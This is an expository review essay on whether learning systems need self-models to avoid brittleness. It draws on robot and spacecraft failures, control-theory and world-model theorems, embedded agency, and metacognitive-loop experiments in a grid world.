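# Self-models, self-explanation and the brittleness of learning systems

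## What the claim says: brittleness, self-models and self-explanation

A learning system is brittle if its performance drops sharply when conditions differ slightly from those it was built or trained for. Researchers in artificial intelligence have attributed brittleness to narrow training data, poor sensors and many other causes. One long-standing explanation is that brittle systems lack a self-model, a representation that predicts something about the system containing it. On this view, a system without a self-model cannot detect that it is failing, work out why, or repair the fault.

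Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, called brittleness arguably the most important problem in the field and gave two examples. In the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles held by the US Defense Department's research agency, one entrant "kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see". In the second example, operators commanded a satellite to turn and look at something away from Earth but did not include a command to turn back, and once it had turned, it could receive no further commands. Anderson and Perlis argue that an expectation of forward progress would have given the vehicle a first step toward recovery, and that a satellite with a general expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have used the silence to recover.

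### The fence and the satellite

Anderson and Perlis name neither machine. The vehicle was probably Team Caltech's, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe called Bob. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), it veered off course 1.3 miles into a 142-mile route, went through a fence, and couldn't get back through when it tried to return. *Opportunity by the Sea*, in Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science, adds that Bob had apparently swerved around a large shadow, and that the fence was barbed wire, which people also find hard to see. The details are uncertain. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* reports that Bob knocked down part of a fence at a road crossing and went no further. Nagle (2004), in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, quotes DARPA's statement that the vehicle was "command-disabled", so people, not the software, seem to have ended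 the attempt.

The satellite is harder to identify, but Voyager 1 came close to the same fate in December 1979. NASA's *Radio Contact with Voyager 1 Lost* (1979) reported that the radio link broke when controllers commanded the probe to turn for a course correction. It also said that the automatic program meant to turn the probe back had apparently not done so. NASA later traced the loss to an optical sensor that had locked on to the star Alpha Centauri instead of Canopus. Controllers restored contact by sending commands from Earth.

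Anderson and Perlis define a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects performance. The wire was a perturbation in the world, and the satellite's new orientation was one in the system. Distribution shift is narrower. It is a difference between the data or conditions a system met in training and those it meets in use. *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (Schmill, Oates and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of someone who has spent a lifetime in the desert and suddenly stands on a skating rink. The person has learned to walk, but never on ice. Strictly, only something that learns can meet a distribution shift, so the satellite, which followed an incomplete list of commands, did not meet one. Bob fits the term loosely. Its team had tuned it on practice ground, and it had twice completed a qualifying course of concrete barriers and similar obstacles,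 but barbed wire in the desert was unlike them.

### What a self-model can be a model of

A world model is a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Bob had something like a crude world model, since its computers used laser scanners and cameras to rate each possible move, but the wire evidently did not register in that model. A self-model would have predicted something about Bob, such as how fast its position should change at a given throttle. The two kinds of model overlap, because a vehicle's position is a fact about both the vehicle and the desert.

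Bob did have some self-monitoring. Engineering & Science describes one onboard computer that estimated the car's location, heading and slope, and another that read the diagnostic system mechanics use. Anderson and Perlis think the vehicle at the fence specifically lacked an expectation to compare such readings with.

Self-models also differ in what they represent. Some describe the body. Schmill and colleagues suggest that a vehicle stuck on an embankment might have diagnosed its own failure if it had had a model of its control and sensing capabilities. Others predict performance. One of Anderson and Perlis's learning agents kept a running expectation of its average reward per turn. A self-model may also cover internal states, such as what the system has stored. When a user told one of Anderson and Perlis's dialogue programs to "Send the Metro to Boston", it detected that it had no stored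 meaning for "Metro" and asked for one. A system can also model the reasons for its behaviour. Another program recorded each step by which it turned "the Boston train" into one particular train, so when the user replied "No", it could return to the step that had probably gone wrong and choose a different train. Success in modelling one of these is weak evidence of success with the others, since a robot with an excellent model of its limbs may have no model of its own reasoning.

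Metacognition is the process of monitoring and controlling one's own reasoning or learning. It may use a self-model, which is a representation rather than a process. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) defines metacognition similarly, as monitoring of ongoing performance that triggers corrective control when needed. The term is used loosely for language models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature, found no consensus on its meaning and noted that many papers apply it to any procedure in which a model reflects on an output and revises it. A language model can reread and rewrite an answer without predicting anything about itself, so a study of "metacognition" need not be a study of self-models.

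"Self-explanation" can mean a system's account of why it behaved as it did. It can also mean a learner explaining the material to itself, as when a student goes through a worked algebra problem and says why each line follows from the one before. This second kind doesn't require a self-model, because the student is explaining algebra, although a line the student can't explain is a useful sign of a gap in understanding.

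A system's account of its behaviour is faithful if it names what actually caused the behaviour, whether or not it sounds plausible. In an early test of Bob, several computers rated each possible move, and a strong enough negative rating from one of them could veto it. Bob was supposed to make a U-turn to the left, but the sun was low and in view, one computer registered a huge obstacle, and Bob drove straight on until a pole blocked the sun. It would be plausible but false to say that Bob drove on because the way ahead was clearer. A faithful account would say that an obstacle reading vetoed the turn, even though no obstacle was there. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, a preprint on what AI might take from human wisdom, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) point out that AI systems can confabulate false explanations for their outputs. They add that human explanations may arise in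 a similar way, since on one theory people observe what they did and reason backwards to a likely cause. A repair that starts from a confabulated cause will probably target the wrong part.

### From noticing to repair

The claim relies on a causal chain in which a system notices a failure, diagnoses its cause, chooses a repair, and checks whether the repair worked. Anderson and Perlis shorten this to "note, assess, guide" and build it into software they call the metacognitive loop. If the check shows that the first response failed, Schmill and colleagues' system moves down its list of responses until one succeeds, or else asks for help or turns to other work.

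Here, "notice" means to compare an expectation with an observation and register a mismatch. On Anderson and Perlis's account, the vehicle at the fence failed at this step. It was driving but not advancing, and no part of its software treated that combination as a sign of trouble, so diagnosis and repair could not begin.

Other entrants in the race seem to have failed at a later step in the chain. SciAutonics I left the route at mile 0.75, and DARPA records that its sensors tried to find the route again for 90 minutes while the vehicle did not move. The vehicle had evidently detected that it was off course, but its remedy did not work and it did not switch to a better one. The Golem Group's vehicle stopped on a steep hill, in gear and with the engine running, because it had too little throttle. A monitor that reported "no progress" would have been correct there, but of little use without a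 diagnosis that identified the throttle as the cause.

STEREO Behind, a NASA spacecraft that observes the Sun, had nearly the same kind of expectation built in that Anderson and Perlis wanted for their satellite. Its timer reset the craft if no command arrived for three days. Science 2.0's *Still No Contact With NASA's Sunwatching Probe* describes a test on October 1, 2014, in which the timer fired on schedule and the craft reset. Detecting the silence and resetting was not enough to restore contact, because the signal that followed was very weak and quickly faded, and NASA had received no other by the time of that account.

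Not every failure calls for the whole chain. Anderson and Perlis say that a system that can't find the cause may still gain by asking for help, trying things more or less at random, or giving up and working on something else. The chain also doesn't have to run inside one machine. When Voyager 1 went silent, people on the ground noticed, found the fault, sent the commands and confirmed the result. Self-repair is a change that a system makes to its own output, parameters or structure to restore performance after a fault, and it matters most where no people are available to do the repair. When a language model repairs its own answer, this is usually called self-correction, or "intrinsic" self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback.

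Mineault and colleagues describe a present-day counterpart of the fence. They asked several leading models, since superseded, for a web application for practising three chess endgames, each a mate in one move. The models wrote competent code for the board and the draggable pieces, but most often supplied invalid positions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had tools and feedback available and had already imported chess libraries that could have checked the positions, but it persisted with its bad strategy. Mineault and colleagues read this as missing metacognition, while granting that newer models may not make this mistake. A plainer reading is that the program lacked a check on chess positions, which requires a model of chess rather than a model of the programmer.

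### Two claims in one

"Learning systems need self-models" can mean that no system is robust without a self-model, or that adding one makes a system more robust. Anderson and Perlis make both claims. They call metacognitive skills the key to "any useful kind of" non-brittleness, and they report that adding their metacognitive loop improved several kinds of system, though those reports bear only on the second claim.

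Even if adding a self-model helped in every experiment, there could be other routes to the same robustness, such as a sensor that detects barbed wire, training on many fences, or a fixed rule. Voyager 2 has such a rule. On July 21, 2023, a series of commands inadvertently pointed its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. NASA explained at the time that the probe resets its orientation several times a year and would next do so on October 15. Because these resets follow a schedule, the probe doesn't need to expect contact with Earth or monitor it. (The reset proved unnecessary because, according to NASA's *Mission Update* (2023), a powerful signal from an antenna in Canberra had made the craft turn back by August 4.) Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, claimed that layers of simple, situation-specific controllers could reach the robustness of human intelligence. Anderson and Perlis reject this and want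 a reasoning layer on top that can retrain the others. An experiment in which such a layer helps does not settle the dispute, because Brooks's approach might achieve the same robustness.

Even if self-models are necessary for robustness, adding one might do nothing. Like STEREO Behind's timer, it may be useless without the other things a robust system needs. Or the system may already have one. If a mathematical argument shows that every robust agent must encode certain facts about itself, patterns learned in ordinary training could already meet that requirement, making a separate self-model redundant.

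Some of the usual evidence establishes neither claim. *Metacognitive AI* (2024) makes its case for the field with a list of failures, including a robot taxi that dragged a woman 20 feet and game-playing agents that need retraining after slight changes to their environment. The list shows that systems fail, but not that a self-model would have prevented any of these failures. Anderson and Perlis also cite studies in which students who judged their own learning more accurately did better academically, but that is a correlation, and good students may simply be good at both.

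There is even some evidence against necessity, at least for long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps and a system gets each one right with probability p. If it never recovers from an error, it completes the task with probability pⁿ, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time (ln 0.8 divided by ln 0.5). A lower ratio means the risk of failure per unit of time falls as the task goes on. Mineault and colleagues put the ratio at about 0.2 for leading language models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and at 0.04 for people. They think the human ratio is so low partly because metacognition lets people recover from errors before they compound.

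But between GPT-4 and Mythos the half-success length rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, while the ratio barely changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models improved by making fewer errors per step, while the basic dynamics stayed the same. If they are right, models became far more reliable on long tasks without becoming much better at recovery. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks did not test what happens after a perturbation. The human figure could also have another explanation, since pooling the results of strong and weak workers lowers the ratio even if none of them ever recovers from an error.

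### What to ask of a study

Evaluating any experiment requires knowing three things: what the system models about itself, what change it faces and whether its training already included that change, and what the experimenters compare it with. A robot that practised with a broken leg and then breaks the same leg has met a perturbation but hardly a distribution shift. The evidence is most often flawed in the choice of comparison.

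Adding a self-model also adds other resources that could improve performance even if the self-prediction were worthless. A monitor uses computation, and a network that predicts its own states has extra parameters and receives an extra training signal. An equal-budget comparison controls for this by giving a system without the self-model the same computation, data or trials. If a language model reviews its own answer, the fair comparison is to spend the same computation on generating several fresh answers and take the most common one. If a vehicle reverses whenever it detects no progress, the fair comparison is a vehicle that reverses every five minutes regardless. If the second vehicle escapes from fences just as often, the benefit came from reversing, and the expectation of progress contributed nothing.

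The spacecraft allow a rough version of this comparison. Voyager 2's scheduled reset would have come 86 days after the bad command. A timer like STEREO Behind's, which acts after three days of silence, would have triggered the same reset 83 days sooner. Because the repair is the same in both cases, the 83-day gain comes from the expectation alone, provided that the reset works.

The system and the outside monitor it is compared with must also have the same information. A monitor with the same sensor readings might predict the system's failures as accurately as the system does. If the system can do better than an equally informed monitor, it has privileged access to itself. If it can't, its self-model may still be worth building, but engineers could install that model in a separate monitor without losing accuracy.

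## Mathematical arguments: must a robust system model itself?

Experiments can't establish that every robust system needs a self-model, but a proof could. Since 1970 researchers have proved several related theorems, including one that a good regulator must be a model of what it regulates and one that a robust agent must learn a model of its world. Each theorem derives something about what a system must contain from how well it performs. The models in these theorems are of the environment, so showing that a system must also model itself takes a further argument, which works in some cases and fails in others.

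### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances. Examples are an airport control tower and the part of a cow's brain that holds its blood temperature constant. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system in some state s and a regulator that takes an action r, which together determine an outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes scatter. An optimal regulator makes this entropy as small as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, r = h(s), and they count such a regulator as a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

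The proof is short. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the others, leaving a single action for each state.

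Whether h can reasonably be called a "model" depends on the task. Let s be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let r be 0 or 1, and let the outcome record whether they match. A regulator that copies s produces a match every time, so the outcome has zero entropy, and its actions match the system's state exactly. If the outcome instead depends only on r, a regulator that always chooses 0 also gives an outcome with zero entropy. This regulator satisfies the theorem because a constant function is still a function of s, but its actions carry no information about s.

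Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that Conant and Ashby prove only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning a fixed rule from situations to actions, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, goes slightly further, granting that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then used that to choose its action. But equivalent behaviour doesn't show that anything inside the regulator works out the state. Conant and Ashby themselves concede that other regulators, which they call "unnecessarily complex", may do equally well without being models, so the "every" in their title is too strong.

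Even a flawless version of the theorem would not concern self-models, because s stands for events in the system outside the regulator. Conant and Ashby add that if the system's statistics drift, the mapping h must change with them. They don't describe how a regulator would detect that its mapping was out of date, which is the problem brittle systems have.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repair the theorem by changing what "model" means. The agent's internal state determines its action, and each sensor reading updates that state. An observer picks a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent regulates if some non-empty set R of these combinations lies inside the good set and the coupled system, once in R, stays in R. For each agent state, the observer can then list the environment states that accompany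 it in R and treat the list as the agent's belief about the environment. For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only between 19 and 22 degrees and off only between 21 and 25, the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees.

The proof shows that staying in R is the same condition as updating the belief correctly. If the system moves from one combination in R to another, the new environment state must be on the list for the new agent state, which is what it means for the belief to have updated correctly. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, with no assumption about simplicity.

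The theorem covers agents that regulate their own internal state, such as an organism holding its body temperature steady, but even then the model is of the environment rather than the agent itself. The model can also be trivial. In Virgo and colleagues' example, a doorstop has one state and therefore one unchanging "belief", that the door is in one of the positions it ought to be in. The model for Voyager 2's scheduled reset is only slightly richer. An observer could attribute beliefs about the antenna's direction to the probe's timer, but they would depend only on the date.

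### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which the control theorists Francis and Wonham proved in 1976, uses a stricter notion of model. A small system illustrates it. Let x be a vehicle's distance from its target, u the control it applies, and x' the distance one step later:

x' = x + b·u + d

Here b is the strength of the vehicle's motor and d is a constant outside push, such as a crosswind. With b = 1 and no wind, the rule u = −0.5x halves the error at each step. With d = 1, the error settles at 2, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. An engineer who knows the wind's strength can cancel it by using u = −0.5x − 1, and the error goes to zero. But if the motor later weakens to b = 0.5, the correction is too small and the error settles at 2 again.

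Now let the controller keep a running sum z of its past errors, and set u = −0.5x − 0.1z. The system can come to rest only at x = 0, because any remaining error keeps changing the sum. This holds for both motors, with the sum settling at 10 for the strong one (b = 1) and at 20 for the weak one (b = 0.5). When the error is zero, the sum obeys z' = z, the same equation as a constant wind, so the sum is the controller's internal model of the wind. If the wind varied as a sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

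Francis and Wonham proved the general version for linear systems with finitely many variables and unchanging laws, where a second linear system, the generator, produces the disturbances and the signals to follow. If a controller keeps the whole loop stable, drives the error to zero, and goes on doing so after small changes to certain parameters, then it must use feedback from the variable it regulates and contain a copy of the generator's dynamics. Roughly, this is because the feedback signal vanishes at zero error, so the controller has to generate the signal that cancels the disturbance itself. Wonham (2018) describes feedback and the internal model as both necessary and sufficient for robust linear control. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) gives an if-and-only-if version with one copy for each regulated output. *Robust Regulation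 of MIMO systems* (2017) states that the controller needs only the part of the generator's dynamics that doesn't die away by itself.

Of all the results here, this one has the most concrete model and the narrowest scope. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that nonlinear systems have no equally general counterpart without extra structural conditions. He offers a looser result that doesn't need linearity. He treats world and regulator as programs and asks by how many bits, Δ, the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world's output. If the two programs share M bits of information, the probability of that particular pair, given the output, is at most a constant times 2^(M−Δ). A regulator that saves 20 bits while sharing only 5 with its world gets a factor of about one in 33,000. (Nobody can compute these shortest descriptions exactly, so any application has to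 use ordinary compression as a stand-in.)

In both cases the model describes something outside the controller. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit in an abstract version of the principle, where the environment that produces the disturbances receives no input from the controller or the machine it controls. The running sum compensates for a weak motor without representing the motor separately, because the value it settles on depends only on the ratio of d to b. It can't compensate for a motor wired backwards (b = −1), because the feedback then pushes the wrong way. The loop is no longer stable, so the principle no longer applies.

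### Robustness to shifts requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, address distribution shift directly. The model in their paper is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. Such a network predicts what happens if someone intervenes to change a variable, which correlations alone don't.

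The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff, or utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a classifier labels an image, and that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. The shifts are "local interventions", each of which changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, and random mixtures of them. For almost all such tasks, one can reconstruct the causal network of every variable that influences the utility from an agent's optimal policies across all these shifts. If the agent has a small regret δ instead of none, the error in the reconstruction grows linearly with δ. The converse also holds, so an approximately correct causal model is necessary and sufficient for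 this kind of robustness.

A policy can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth +2 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, compared with leaving it at home. A questioner who doesn't know the chance of rain, p, asks what the agent would do if something forced the weather to stay dry with probability q and otherwise left it alone. The umbrella's expected advantage is 3p(1 − q) − 1. If p is 2/3, an optimal agent carries the umbrella when q is below 1/2 and leaves it when q is above 1/2, so the questioner can calculate p from the switching point. Repeating the questions with the air pressure forced low and then high shows whether pressure affects rain. The proof applies the same kind of search to all the variables. Richens and Everitt also tried the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables and measured how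 its errors varied with the agent's regret.

The theorem is close to the claim about brittleness, but two of its conditions leave self-models outside its scope. First, Richens and Everitt exclude shifts that change the agent's decision, such as a fault that makes the wheels turn right when the agent chose left. They do allow shifts that remove some of the agent's inputs, as a dead sensor would. But the network that the policies reveal covers the causes of the utility, and a sensor that merely reports on those causes is not one of them. Second, the theorem assumes a good policy for each shift. It does not address how the agent notices which shift has happened, the step at which the driverless vehicle at the fence failed. In the idealised case, the agent simply knows.

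### Competence at many goals requires a world model

Most agents do affect their environments. Richens and colleagues (2025) cover that case with an environment that has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities P(s'|s, a) of moving from state s to state s' after action a. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. Goals can be chains of up to n sub-goals, and for each one the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the policy alone, an outsider can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

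√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition happens half the time, an agent that is optimal on chains of 51 sub-goals lets us estimate its probability P to within 0.1, and optimality on chains of 201 narrows this to 0.05. An agent only half as successful as the best possible on chains of 101 also lets us estimate P to within 0.1.

The proof uses either-or goals. The agent must try action a in state s a hundred times, and it commits at the outset to either at most k of the tries leading to s' or more than k doing so. If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is around 30. Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank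 roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even its optimal policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. The rule u = −0.5x doesn't need one either, because it serves a single goal and the theorem applies only to agents competent at many. Richens and colleagues also caution that although the world model is encoded in the policy, the agent may not use it to plan.

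This theorem does imply that the agent has one kind of self-model. The transition probabilities describe what the agent's own actions do, so in a version of the vehicle example with finitely many states, they depend on the motor strength b. An agent that can reach many goals must therefore have learned its motor's effect as well as the layout of the terrain. But the theorem assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed, so it applies to an agent whose motor has always been weak but not to one whose motor has just failed.

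*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) removes several of these restrictions. It allows policies with random choices and limits only the average regret over a set of tests, so an agent may do badly on a few. Most of its theorems also apply to agents that see only part of the state. Nayebi calls such results "selection theorems" because good performance selects for certain internal structure.

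The method turns predictions into bets. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow, and the agent bets for or against the event. If the event has a 90% chance, the regret is about 0.89 times the probability that the agent puts on the wrong bet. An average regret of 0.05 on such tests therefore means that the agent puts an average probability of at most about 6% on the wrong bet. Bets at even odds reveal only which outcome is more likely. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds, and finds the odds at which the agent switches.

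The result about memory matters most for robustness. Two histories can end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, for example if the event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way after both, so its average regret over the pair is at least 0.44. The agent can have low regret only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

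None of Nayebi's theorems or corollaries is about an agent predicting its own body, memory or policy, though some of the paper's language suggests a self-model. One corollary shows that memory must track "regimes", hidden conditions that change which bet is best, wherever they matter. Nayebi compares the variables that track regimes with functional primitives of emotion and with the homeostatic signals that regulate an animal's behaviour. These variables are inside the agent, but they track the situation in which it is being tested. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

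### From a model of the world to a model of oneself

The memory result can still apply to an agent's own parts, because the mathematics does not require the hidden condition to lie outside the agent. For the earlier vehicle without wind, x' = x + b·u, where b = 1 if the motor is wired correctly and b = −1 if it is wired backwards. Under the rule u = −0.5x, a correctly wired vehicle that starts at 24 and a miswired one that starts at 8 both move to 12. Their readings are now the same, but the correct next control is −6 for the first and +6 for the second. No rule that uses only the current reading can get both right, so the vehicle's memory must differ according to its own wiring.

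This argument requires that the agent's parts vary and that the right action depends on how they vary. If every motor had b = −1, the designer could reverse the sign of the rule, and the vehicle would not need to keep track of b. If the vehicle's paint faded, the system itself would change, but no decision would depend on it. Some faults also affect performance without requiring a different rule. The cases below start from 8.

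| Motor and rule | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 1, fixed rule | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| b = 0.5, fixed rule | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.375 |
| b = −1, fixed rule | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| b = 0.5, rule that estimates b | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| b = −1, rule that estimates b | 8 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

The fixed rule multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5b at each step, so the error shrinks for any b between 0 and 4. With the motor at half strength, the factor is 0.75 instead of the healthy motor's 0.5, so the vehicle still reaches its target, but more slowly. With the motor reversed, the factor is 1.5 and the error grows without limit.

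An agent with a self-model can do better. It applies u = −4, sees x go from 8 to 12, and computes b = (12 − 8)/(−4) = −1. From then on it divides its control by its estimate of b, and the error halves at each step. Robots that estimate their own damage do something similar with many more quantities. The estimate also speeds up recovery with the weak motor, although the fixed rule would have reached the target anyway. If b = 0, the agent can diagnose the fault perfectly but can't compensate for it, because its control has no effect on x.

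The estimate can also do harm. Suppose the motor is healthy but a gust adds 5 during the first step, so x goes from 8 to 9. The agent attributes the whole change to its motor, computes b = −0.25, and applies u = 18, which raises the error to 27. The fixed rule would have reduced it to 4.5. One more observation corrects the estimate, but by then a vehicle near a cliff could have gone over it. A practical estimator would average over many steps, but would take longer to detect a real fault.

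The agent can recover from the reversal without estimating b. If it follows the rule "if the error grew, reverse the sign of the control", its error also goes 8, 12, 6, 3, exactly as with the self-model, and the rule takes less computation. Control engineers have designed adaptive controllers for motors of unknown sign along related lines. These controllers vary the strength and direction of the feedback until the error shrinks, without estimating b.

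Still, after the switch the rule stores one bit, "normal" or "reversed", which depends on how the vehicle is wired. The bit predicts which way the motor will push, so whether it counts as a self-model is partly a matter of definition. The argument from memory requires only this bit. So there is a mathematical basis for the claim that robust systems need self-models, but only very limited ones, when a fault reverses the best action and the agent must recover without being told what has changed.

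### Why a complete self-model is impossible

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains two obstacles to giving a system a complete model of itself, which a designer might try in order to avoid choosing which parts to model. The paper is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, unlike a person playing a video game, who is outside the game.

One obstacle is size. An agent is part of its environment, so if it modelled the environment in every detail, it would need a self-model as large as itself. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". If a robot has a gigabyte of memory, a full record of that memory fills it and leaves no room for anything that would use the record. Compression helps only where the contents are repetitive. A program can contain its own source code, as some of Demski and Garrabrant's example agents do, but source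 code is far less than a record of everything the program is doing at the moment, including its work on the record.

The other obstacle is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the future route of a road when the construction crew will see the map and intends to build a different route, so no map can be accurate. An agent is in the same position if it predicts its next action and then does something else. This behavior can be useful, because one way to make a learner try unfamiliar actions is to have it deviate whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

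Even an agent with no such rule can choose badly because it can reason about its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take either $5 or $10 and can reason about its own source code. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more. If it finds one, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence whose condition is false counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any statement for which this can be proved can itself be proved. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

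Probabilities don't remove the problem. An agent certain that it won't take the $10 has to divide zero by zero to work out what would follow if it did. Giving that action a small probability makes the calculation possible, but doesn't make the result sensible. In another of their examples, an agent almost always turns left and believes that only a cosmic ray damaging its circuits could make it turn right. It therefore expects turning right to go badly, and keeps turning left.

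An estimate of b avoids both obstacles. It is a single number, so it fits. It also describes something that already exists, since computing the motor's sign doesn't change the sign. The estimate doesn't include the agent's choice, so the agent can use it to calculate the result, x + b·u, of any possible control u, including those it will never apply. It can then compare controls without first predicting which it will pick.

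Even a partial self-model can produce a prediction that the agent's own reaction makes false. "I am about to fail" takes up very little memory, but an agent that predicts this and asks for help may then succeed. It can avoid the contradiction by predicting what would happen if it carried on alone, but it can then check the prediction only when it does carry on alone. Sometimes a prediction exists that stays true after the agent has reacted to it. For example, an agent that turns left with probability 1 − p whenever it predicts a left turn with probability p can predict 0.5 and be correct. Game theorists use equilibria of this kind when players predict one another.

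A partial self-model also cannot represent faults in the parts it leaves out. Suppose the vehicle's motor is fine but its position sensor is wired backwards, so that a true distance of 8 reads as −8. The agent applies u = +4, the true distance rises to 12, and the reading goes to −12. The agent computes b = −1 from the readings, reverses its control, and recovers along the same path as before (8, 12, 6, 3). The repair works, but the diagnosis is false, so an engineer who relied on the estimate would replace a working motor.

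## Experiments with agents that monitor their own performance

In the motor example, an agent recovered from a fault by estimating a single number about itself. Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, gave learning agents a few such numbers, changed the rewards without warning, and measured how well the agents recovered. The agents followed the note, assess, guide cycle that Anderson and Perlis had proposed for cases like the vehicle at the fence. More recent learners monitor their own learning in other ways, and researchers have tested some of them more strictly.

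### The loop inside a learner

A Q-learning agent keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation, with later rewards counting for less. After every action, it moves the matching estimate toward the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. Anderson and colleagues' agent closed half the gap at each update, discounted later rewards by 10% per step, and chose the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time, moving at random otherwise. Random moves eventually reveal any change in the rewards, so even an ordinary Q-learner adapts, but slowly.

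The metacognitive loop gives the learner a few stored expectations about its own performance. The fullest set in these experiments covers the reward at each rewarding square, the number of turns between rewards, and the average reward per turn. A violation is a reward of an unexpected size, a wait three times longer than expected, or an average that has dropped to 85% of its expected level. After three violations, the agent applies a repair. It can discard its table and learn from scratch, or keep the table and make more random moves for a while.

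Waiting for three violations is a crude form of assessment. A later version of the software adds an explicit diagnosis between the violation and the repair. *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, by Schmill, Josyula and colleagues, traces one pass through it. Suppose the agent steps left into a square that usually holds a reward. It expects to receive the reward, and it expects its horizontal position to drop by one and its vertical position to stay the same. If both positions are correct but no reward arrives, the loop records "reward not received". The possible diagnoses are that a sensor has failed or that the agent's predictions no longer fit the world. The second diagnosis leads to repairs to the Q-table, such as resetting it or changing a learning parameter. The loop tries the repair it rates highest first. If that fails, it lowers its rating of both the repair and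 the diagnosis, so the next repair may address a different cause.

The designer supplies the first expectations, and the system can adjust them as it gains experience. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues argue in *The Metacognitive Loop* that a small set of general repairs, such as trying again or checking equipment, can handle nearly any anomaly in any system, but their evidence consists of pilot studies in a few domains. The grid-world experiment has the most quantitative results.

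### The grid-world experiment

Anderson and colleagues placed a Q-learner in an 8×8 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. Whenever it collected a reward, it restarted from a random square. After 10,000 turns, enough for it to learn a good policy, the experimenters abruptly changed the two rewards. They tried 22 such changes, running each 20 times and following the learner for another 10,000 turns. They scored it by its reward per turn as a fraction of the best possible. With rewards of 10 and −10, for example, the best possible is 1.43 per turn, because the average walk to the good corner takes 7 moves.

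They estimated the size of each change with the formula

degree = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

where T is the number of squares from which the best direction of travel changes, V⁺ is the number of penalties that become rewards, and V⁻ is the number of rewards that become penalties. If the corners go from [10, −10] to [−10, 10], the best direction reverses in all 64 squares, one penalty becomes a reward, and one reward becomes a penalty. The degree is 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8, the highest in the experiment. Going from [25, 5] to [5, 25] also reverses every direction but changes no signs, so it scores 4. Going from [19, 21] to [21, 19] scores 0, since the learner should still walk to the nearer corner.

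A penalty that becomes a reward gets the largest weight because the learner has good reason to avoid it. Even from the square next to that corner, the learner steps in only about one time in 80, since it moves at random on one turn in 20 and then picks one of four directions. Anderson and colleagues give a reason for each term in the formula but don't derive the weights.

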